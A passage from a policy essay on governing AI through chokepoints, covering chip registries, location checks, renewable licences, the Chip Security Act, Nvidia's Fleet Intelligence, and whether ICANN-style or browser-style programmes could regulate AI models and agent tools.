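A chip's location helps a regulator only if the regulator knows where the chip is supposed to be. A chip registry would give each chip a unique identifier and record its movements from factory to scrapyard, much as nuclear inspectors keep accounts of uranium. Starting the record should be fairly easy, because fewer than two dozen factories could make sufficiently advanced chips in 2023. Keeping it accurate is harder. Feldgoise points out that a chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user.

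CSET therefore wants one organisation to be responsible for knowing each chip's intended location, however often the chip changes hands. That organisation could be BIS, the chip's designer or a trusted third party. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* objects that tracking does not fit the way companies build, deploy and move chips. The objection is weaker for large data centres, which seldom move their hardware, than for chips still in the supply chain. A registry would also have helped Malaysia, whose trade minister had to ask Washington who had imported Nvidia's chips.

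### Licences that expire

Location checks and registries give investigators leads. A renewable licence would enforce a rule automatically:

1. The designer builds a regulator's public key into the chip.
2. The regulator signs a licence that allows a particular chip to do a certain amount of work.
3. The chip checks the signature and counts down as it runs.
4. The owner applies for another licence before the allowance runs out. If the regulator refuses, the chip slows down or stops.

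In one design from the research organisation RAND, an unlicensed chip would run at 1% of its normal performance. Intel already sells something similar, a service that unlocks extra features on a processor when the customer pays.

The circuits would take up little space. Ansari describes a design by the researcher James Petrie that scatters security blocks of about 40,000 transistors each across the chip. Ten thousand blocks would need about 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. Time is a greater obstacle than space. Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years before enough of the new chips were in use. If chip makers had started in 2026, the system would have become useful between about 2032 and 2034.

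### What exists and what is still an idea

In April 2026, Ansari rated the readiness of 20 mechanisms. The table lists the ones that matter most here. "Near-term" means a mechanism needs engineering but no basic research, and "needs research" means it is plausible but has no working prototype.

| Mechanism | Ansari's rating | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections of data centres | Deployable now | Established methods from other fields |
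| Attestation for cloud customers | Near-term as a tool for regulators | A commercial feature of the H100 |
| Location checks in software | Near-term | Prototypes, and Nvidia's own tool |
| Chip registry | Near-term | Customs data, but no full registry |
| Attestation that could withstand a hostile government holding the chip | Needs research | Designs |
| Counters that report a chip's total computation | Needs research | Counters intended for debugging |
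| Renewable licences and off-switches | Needs research | Designs |
| Licences that several governments must approve | Speculative | A concept |

The rating for location checks already looks cautious. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports these checks, points to working prototypes on H100s, and Nvidia has since announced that it will require some customers to use its own location-checking software.

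### The Chip Security Act

In May 2025 a bipartisan group of eight US House members introduced a bill to make companies such as Nvidia include location technology in chips they export (Reuters, *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling*, 2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. By July, Senate leaders planned to add the bill to the annual defence bill, according to an article posted by Senator Banks's office (*Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). It was still under negotiation on 18 November, when Rehman expected the final text in December (*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, 2026).

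*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), offered for the House defence bill in June, is the most detailed recent proposal. It would give the Commerce Department 210 days to recommend "chip security mechanisms" and a year to require them for advanced chips sent abroad. Commerce could accept delay-based checks, regular audits, or statements from an American company that it still controls all its chips. It could set different requirements for different regions and companies, and could recommend looser export rules for chips that have the mechanisms. Commerce could therefore comply without tracking any chips electronically, although most coverage describes the bill as mandating location tracking.

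The bill has become weaker over time. Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, notes that the 2025 version gave Commerce 180 days, while the current one gives it a year. The 2025 version also required stronger mechanisms later. Commerce may now choose whether to require them, and might take four years to do so. Rehman suspects pressure from the chip industry. The March version also required companies to tell BIS when a check failed to rule out diversion, but Huizenga's text lets Commerce decide whether they must.

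Huizenga's text says that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a kill switch, a mechanism that blocks chips outside a permitted area, or a physical change to hardware for location checks. However, it does not clearly forbid these measures. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes the 2025 draft as prohibiting features that could disable a chip without due process, which would have been a firmer promise to buyers.

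Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors and a physicist who has designed chips, told Reuters in 2025 that he wanted to stop unlicensed chips from starting up, which this wording is meant to avoid. He now plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require licences to operate advanced chips.

### Nvidia starts checking its customers

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Foster says Nvidia representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarizes his interview with MIT Technology Review, adds that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to the magazine.

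Nvidia's actions support Foster's account. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, free software that lets customers monitor their chips. On 30 November 2026, a week after Jensen Huang's return, it said it would require "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use the software. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the announcement was part of a wider compliance effort. *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (IANS, 2026) says the software will verify the chips' identity and location for audits by BIS.

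According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), Fleet Intelligence combines data from servers with measurements of signal delay and covers more than 100,000 chips. That is still far fewer than the millions of chips Nvidia ships each year. The company has not said when the requirement will start.

Nvidia can impose by contract the location checks that Congress has debated for eighteen months, because neoclouds need its next generation of chips. But Nvidia also earns money from the customers it will be checking. To avoid such a conflict of interest, CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the servers used for the checks. BIS would also need enough staff to follow up on suspicious results, and Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the agency's resources as extremely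 constrained.

### Kill switches and back doors

On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after Washington agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 in China again, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain whether the chip had a back door, a hidden way to gain access to it. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking, and said American experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors, and the regulator published no evidence that they did.

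Days later David Reber, Nvidia's chief security officer, argued in a blog post that a built-in kill switch would give hackers a permanent target and damage trust in American technology. He cited the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US government promoted in 1993 and planned to hold spare keys for. A researcher found a serious flaw in it the next year, and the project failed. Reber accepted optional software that the user controls, such as the feature that finds a lost phone.

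The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that location checks are nothing like the Clipper Chip because the data would stay with companies. It says Nvidia's chips already report their temperature and power use, so adding location would be a small change. Some security companies agree. *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*, a June 2026 NBC report, names GeoComply among the bill's supporters, though GeoComply sells location checks and could profit from the bill.

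Reber's argument is persuasive against renewable licences but much less so against location checks, because a server that times a chip's signed reply cannot switch the chip off. This difference may not reassure foreign buyers, though, because China's regulator complained about tracking as well as shutdown, and Nvidia's software is no longer optional for some customers.

### Checking a treaty

Chips could also help governments verify an agreement to limit AI training. Haydn Belfield, a researcher whose work Ansari discusses, has proposed a treaty on advanced chips modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Inspectors would need to know where each country's chips were and how much training they had done. The bill makes Commerce's record of exported chips optional. Rehman wants it to be compulsory, partly because it could later help inspectors locate chips.

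The second is harder. A counter in each chip could record how much computation it had done. Or a developer could save copies of a model's weights at intervals during training and give inspectors their hashes. The inspectors would later repeat a few stretches of the training and check that the results matched the saved copies. Ansari finds that the tools a treaty would need most are the least developed. Inspectors could already visit data centres and monitor their electricity use, but visits take a lot of labour, and inspectors cannot tell AI training from climate modelling by electricity use alone.

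Ansari argues that treaty hardware need not be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves evidence that inspectors can find. The International Atomic Energy Agency works similarly. It also operates with governments' consent and cannot shut down a reactor remotely, which suggests that a chip treaty would be easier to agree on without off-switches.

Milton Mueller, a veteran of the ICANN disputes, rejects the whole approach. He considers AI computing "just distributed computing" and thinks governing it would require an unrealistic degree of control over computers in general. Ansari calls this the strongest sceptical position. Mueller's case would be much stronger if developers could train leading models across many small sites, but it is still unclear whether they can. A treaty could also come too late, because China is developing its own chip industry and would have to build the same mechanisms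 into its chips voluntarily.

### Who would hold the keys?

Chips that rely on signatures could have the same weakness that DigiNotar exposed in web certificates, so the history of certificates suggests what a government should settle before requiring such chips.

Nvidia currently holds the keys used to certify its chips' identities. CSET's independent operator would take over the location servers but would still rely on chip identities certified by Nvidia. With renewable licences, a regulator would hold the most powerful key. Petrie and colleagues have proposed requiring all or most of a group of governments to approve a licence, much as ICANN needs several volunteers before it can use the root key. Nobody has worked out what would happen if one government failed to answer.

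Few of the proposals explain how anyone would notice a stolen signing key. The Chip Security Act would let Commerce require reports of tampering with chips, but it has no specific provision for a theft from the company that certifies them. A registry would help, because investigators could look for chip identities missing from it. Outsiders would be more likely to notice a theft if they could see each new identity or licence, as they can see new website certificates in Certificate Transparency logs. The nearest equivalent in Ansari's survey is a proposed global registry of chips on a blockchain. Under the Chip Security Act, Commerce's record of chips would be optional and would not have to be public. Companies would object to revealing where all their hardware is, so a public log would probably have to conceal the owners' names.

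Location checks cope best with a stolen key, because BIS could stop relying on the signatures and send inspectors while honest customers' chips kept running. Renewable licences cope much worse. Petrie's design stores the regulator's public key in permanent memory, so nobody could replace it in chips already in use. If the regulator stopped issuing licences with the stolen key, honest customers' chips would eventually stop working. Designers could include a spare key to allow a changeover like ICANN's replacement of the root key, but only before the chips are made.

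Replacing the key holder is the hardest problem. The owner of a chip cannot choose who certifies the key inside it, whereas a website can get its next certificate from another company. BIS could replace a third party that ran the location servers badly, but a foreign company that distrusted an American licensing authority could avoid it only by buying different chips. Licences that Washington could refuse to renew would therefore give even friendly countries a reason to look for another supplier.

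## Could an ICANN or a browser-style programme govern AI?

Whoever controlled AI chips would need rules, money and a way to settle complaints. ICANN and the browser makers have developed their own arrangements over decades, and some people want to copy them for AI. A body like ICANN would let governments, companies and civil society decide together, an approach its supporters call multistakeholder governance. A programme like the browsers' would let large buyers, cloud companies or insurers publish rules and refuse suppliers that broke them.

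### Proposals for an AI version of ICANN

The best-known suggestion came from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, in a July 2024 op-ed. He named ICANN as "another potential model" for global governance, alongside the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Axios' *Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race* (2024).

The fullest plan is Bayer's (2025) *Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes*. The European Union would launch the organisation, which would work only on preventing catastrophes and leave out privacy and bias because countries are unlikely to agree on them. Companies would register each API (the connection through which other programs use a model) that gives access to a high-risk model. A company that broke the organisation's principles could lose its registration or its access keys, or appear on a public list of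 offenders. ICANN would create a top-level domain, .aiapi, so that customers could recognise registered services. Bayer calls the registry an "artificial bottleneck" and accepts that unregistered APIs and private systems could bypass it.

Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, treats ICANN as a success because it has features that the economist Elinor Ostrom found in lasting institutions, such as clear membership, monitoring and penalties that increase gradually. Harré recommends these principles for AI but does not propose an equivalent of ICANN.

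Charles Mok, a Stanford researcher who has held several roles at ICANN, argues against the idea in CircleID's *Do We Need Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance?*. Sophia Bekele, whose company applied to run .africa, nevertheless treated Mok as a supporter in CircleID's *The IRP Docket Speaks Louder Than Theory*. Bekele later cited a 2024 LinkedIn post by Mok, but the passage matches Altman's op-ed, so Mok may only have been sharing the op-ed.

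Some narrower proposals copy only the task of keeping a directory. *Agent Name Service (ANS)* (2025) would give names and certificates to AI agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out tasks. It leaves fees, disputes and control of the root authority to future work. There is no single root yet, and *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (2025) compares five registry designs. *AICID* (2026) proposes a non-profit registry of identifiers for AI systems that contribute to scientific research. ICANN's model suits that job fairly well, because the registry would mainly keep identifiers unique and records accurate.

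### Few people have proposed a browser-style programme

No one seems to have a detailed plan for AI buyers or cloud companies to run a list like a browser's root store. The closest suggestion concerns the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format that lets agents use outside tools such as email and databases. Anthropic released it in 2024, and it now supports more than 170,000 tools.

Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond (2026), in *From TCP/IP to MCP*, draw a lesson from the slow adoption of encrypted web connections. The standard existed by 2000, but half of the most popular websites still did not use encryption by default in 2017. Adoption grew after Let's Encrypt made certificates free, browsers began warning about unencrypted sites and the US government required encryption on federal ones. For MCP, they suggest free security scans, software that warns users when an agent connects to an unverified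 tool, and large buyers that insist on verification.

Insurers could apply similar pressure. Transformer's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, whose authors have ties to an AI insurer, describes a system in which suppliers need insurance to win business contracts and insurers require safeguards before providing it. Fortune (2025) reported that one startup, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, planned to combine a published standard, audits and liability cover. LawAI points out that insurers can also charge riskier customers more and refuse to pay claims.

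A third group of proposals would have governments license private certifiers. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes protecting developers who meet a certifier's standards from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. California's SB 813, a bill described in The Dispatch, offered a similar bargain. Both differ from a browser's programme because joining is voluntary, so a developer could decline certification and continue without the legal protection.

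The incentives differ too. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that private verifiers have no money at stake if they are wrong, whereas an insurer must pay claims. Browser makers don't pay claims either, but they choose certificate authorities on behalf of their own users, while Ball's certifiers would compete for developers' business.

### The argument for copying the internet

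The proposals differ in detail, but the case for governing AI through its chokepoints needs four premises:

1. AI has points that nearly everyone must use.
2. The holders of those points will follow rules that others accept.
3. Leaving costs users more than obeying.
4. Outsiders can notice a breach and replace a holder that fails.

If all four are true, a body like ICANN or a programme like the browsers' could govern AI.

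### AI has no single root

Mark Datysgeld disputes the first premise in a discussion beneath CircleID's *Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance*. Everyone needs the same DNS root for names to work everywhere, which made capture possible. But anyone can copy an open-weight model, retrain it and run it independently. Datysgeld says models can already do a wide range of legal and illegal tasks on a home graphics card with 12 to 16 gigabytes of memory. Mok adds that almost nobody wants "one world, one AI", although people once wanted one internet.

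However, Datysgeld accepts that governments can still influence chip supply, large distribution platforms and public purchasing. He thinks this influence mostly determines who can operate at scale. That is a large concession if the worry is about the most capable models, because training them requires scale. The first premise is therefore roughly true of developers who need thousands of advanced chips, but false of people running existing models at home.

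Bayer's registry would have to create a bottleneck that does not exist. ICANN could add .aiapi to the root, but a program can reach a model just as easily at a .com address. Governments could order cloud companies to refuse unregistered APIs, but Bayer hopes to avoid relying on state coercion.

DigiCert, which sells certificates, would rather use the existing DNS, which it calls a "natural choke point" for AI agents. A company could publish a record of its agents in DNS, and other companies' systems could block any agent that did not match the record. This would help establish whose agent it was, but not whether the model behind it was safe.

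### Who would accept the rules?

People accept ICANN's authority partly because it decides little. Bekele compares ICANN to the keeper of an address book, who has no say over what people write in their letters. Wolfgang Kleinwächter, a former ICANN board member, argues in CircleID's *Internet, Artificial Intelligence and the UN* that AI needs rules much more than the internet did, because technicians could run the internet day to day without great risk.

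Bayer's answer is to limit the organisation to catastrophes, which narrows the subject but does not make the decisions technical. IANA's staff can test whether a server responds correctly, but no comparable test shows whether a model could cause a catastrophe, and a developer could lose billions of dollars if the organisation decided that its model could.

ICANN's record on complaints is also discouraging. Bekele describes cases from its independent review process:

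- Her company won its case over .africa, but she says no court ever tried the evidence of misconduct that it uncovered.
- Dot Registry won too, and ICANN had to pay $235,000 in fees, but the company still did not get .inc, .llc or .llp.
- A dispute over .persiangulf lasted eleven years and cost more than $274,000 in panel fees. It ended in January 2026 because the company that brought it had not legally existed since 2018.

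Bekele has an obvious interest in the subject, and the panels decided the first two cases before the reforms of October 2016. Winning a review also does not prove that the winner deserved the domain. The record is better evidence of a slow and expensive process than of ICANN's capture. But slowness would matter even more in AI, because a model would probably be out of use by the time its company had waited eleven years for a ruling. The browsers' model would be worse in this respect, since a certificate authority that Chrome removes has no panel to go to.

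In *The Struggle Over Digital Infrastructure*, Berjon (2024) doubts that internet governance offers much success to copy, and compares the internet to a failed state in which large platforms control essential services. ICANN never had authority over search or social media, so the comparison is more a warning about how much a narrow body leaves ungoverned than a criticism of how ICANN did its job. Berjon wants stronger international institutions, with more room for each country to make its own choices.

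ICANN also had unusually favourable politics. Mok points out that the United States wanted to hand over the naming system, and that fees on domain names gave ICANN a steady income. American control caused resentment, but it also let one government keep the system together while others argued. That government now opposes a global body for AI. In February 2026 it voted against the resolution appointing a United Nations scientific panel on AI, and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a summit in New Delhi, "We totally reject global governance of AI." China wants to set up a new AI organisation in Shanghai.

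Bayer thinks the EU could lead because other countries trust it more. But trust would not give the EU power over Nvidia or the American cloud companies, and its main chokepoint is ASML. A smaller group of countries that included the United States could impose conditions on chip buyers, but China would probably see this as export controls imposed by more countries.

Mueller and Yoo (2026), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, propose the less ambitious approach of voluntary standards, written by open groups of companies and other interested parties. (This is Alexander Mueller, not the ICANN veteran Milton Mueller.) They call such standards the most promising "second-best" approach when ideal governance is unattainable. The standards need no treaty, but they have little force unless important buyers insist on them.

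### When leaving is cheap

A buyer can impose its terms only if the supplier would rather comply than go elsewhere. Suppose certification under Ball's plan cost $20 million a year. A developer that expected to pay $50 million in misuse claims would join, but a foreign developer of free models that expected to pay nothing would not, even if its models were more dangerous.

Insurance could be harder to refuse. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* notes that business customers routinely reject uninsured suppliers, which in effect prohibits many companies from doing anything they can't insure. But as its title suggests, insurers have been pulling back from AI. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products, endorsements and sets of exclusions, and found that insurers explicitly cover some losses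 and exclude others, while older policies leave many unclear. Insurers cannot attach safety conditions to cover they do not sell, and customers will find it harder to insist on AI cover if most suppliers have none.

How hard it is to leave other chokepoints depends on whether users stay because they want one shared system or because they have no substitute. An agent developer who replaced MCP with a better format of their own would lose access to most existing tools, but would lose much less if everyone else switched too. Chinese AI companies could not solve their chip shortage by all leaving Nvidia at once, because someone would still have to make enough good chips. This difference helps explain why Russia could move its internet providers to a national name system by law, while China has spent more than a decade building up its chip industry.

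Nvidia's CUDA software is a mixed case, because buyers depend on Nvidia for both reasons. Export controls may make Chinese developers less dependent on CUDA, because the controls push them towards domestic chips at the same time, so programmers, tools and shared code can move together. Each developer who stays with Huawei then makes it easier for others to stay, even if Washington later allows more Nvidia sales.

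Certificates are a mixed case too. A website needs a certificate from an authority that the main browsers accept, but it can usually switch to another such authority. Nexperia's chips fit neither explanation, because each carmaker could have used other chips, given time to approve them.

The distinction is therefore more useful for predicting how a holder will lose its power than for predicting how much damage it can do in a week. The damage from a sudden cut-off depends mostly on how quickly users can switch.

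### Noticing a breach and replacing the holder

Google knows which certificates it requested for google.com, so it can spot a false one by checking a public log. Few tests for AI are as clear. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) argues that the market cannot reliably distinguish trustworthy systems from those whose makers only appear responsible. A programme could remove developers for filing reports late, as browsers remove certificate authorities, but developers who report on time might still have dangerous models.

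*Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) proposes avoiding this problem by checking what an agent is about to do. Before a company's agent paid an invoice, for example, one independent service might confirm the supplier's identity and another that the goods had arrived. The system would apply a rule fixed in advance and record the decision in a log that nobody could secretly alter. The idea for the log comes partly from Certificate Transparency. The system could expose many unauthorised actions, but only where someone had written a suitable rule.

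Checks would also have to continue after approval. Bucknall and colleagues describe an unofficial MCP tool for the email service Postmark that worked normally for 15 versions before it began secretly copying emails to an outside server. Strict rules could be hard to introduce. They cite a study of remote MCP servers with access controls, in which 96.6% of those tested had a flaw in one method of registering users' software. Chrome can refuse a certificate authority that breaks its rules because plenty of others comply, but a programme that refused every flawed server would have had almost none of the tested servers left to recommend.

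Browsers replace certificate authorities fairly often. *Safeguarding Internet Trust* calculates that browsers stop trusting a major one every 1.23 years on average. Codecraft Papers reports that major browsers removed TrustCor in 2022 after concerns about its governance and possible links to intelligence services.

An agent's owner could replace most tools just as easily. A leading model would be harder to replace, and nobody can yet replace ASML. GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns that because many businesses depend on the same few model developers, one fault could cause losses for all those businesses at once. An insurer that lost confidence in one developer might have to reconsider its cover for every client that used that developer's models.

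Replacing the organisation that makes the rules is harder still. MCP has two lead maintainers with lifetime appointments. The foundation that looks after it limits its top membership tier to eight members, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Each top-tier member gets a seat on the governing board, while the next tier shares one seat and the lower tiers have none.

By contrast, a committee of ten randomly chosen contributors appoints the leaders of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's standards. Influence is still uneven despite the organisation's openness. The most influential 10% of contributors wrote between 32% and 42% of draft standards in the 2010s. But twenty eligible participants can start a process to remove a leader.

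Agent tools come closest to meeting all four premises. A few companies make the software that connects agents to tools, those companies already share a format, and users can replace a bad tool without replacing everything else. A browser-style programme could start with agent tools and set modest rules, such as requiring signed code and a public record of changes. Leading AI models are a much worse fit, because governments don't agree on the rules and customers have few alternatives if a developer breaks the rules.

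### Would a new gatekeeper do more harm?

*The Forgotten Preconditions for a Well-Functioning Internet* (Goodell, 2021) rejects the aim of these proposals. It argues that a system that needs worldwide agreement gives power to whoever settles the disagreements, and that gatekeepers already control four essential parts of online life: access, names, trust and reputation.

Two of Goodell's examples come from email. The standards for checking a sender's domain advised mail servers not to reject messages solely because a check failed. Google nevertheless made Gmail routinely treat unauthenticated messages as spam. The checks were useful, but Google's decision effectively forced mail operators around the world to adopt them if their users wanted to reach Gmail.

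The other example is SORBS, an Australian organisation that published a list of internet addresses associated with spam. Many mail operators used the list to reject messages, and for years SORBS told people who wanted their addresses removed to donate to charity. Because SORBS wrote the list but the operators did the blocking, nobody was clearly responsible for handling complaints. Insurers and large buyers could create the same problem if they all relied on one list of approved AI suppliers.

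Goodell would let people choose their own names for the sites they use, and would derive official addresses from cryptographic keys so that no authority had to assign them. The *OpenAgenet / OAN White Paper* (2026) proposes a more moderate system for agents, in which many independently governed directories could recognise each other.

These designs spread power more widely but still require trust. An address derived from a key proves that a site holds the key, but a newcomer still has to learn which key belongs to Google. Gatekeepers have also sometimes protected people, as when browser makers blocked a certificate that Kazakhstan used to intercept web traffic. Goodell's argument is more persuasive against Bayer's registry, which would create a new means of control before anyone knew whether it could prevent a catastrophe, than against rules for chip supply, where a few companies and governments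 already have the power and the choice is whether to limit how they use it. For agent tools, a warning that users can override would protect them less than a ban but give the list's owner less power to abuse.
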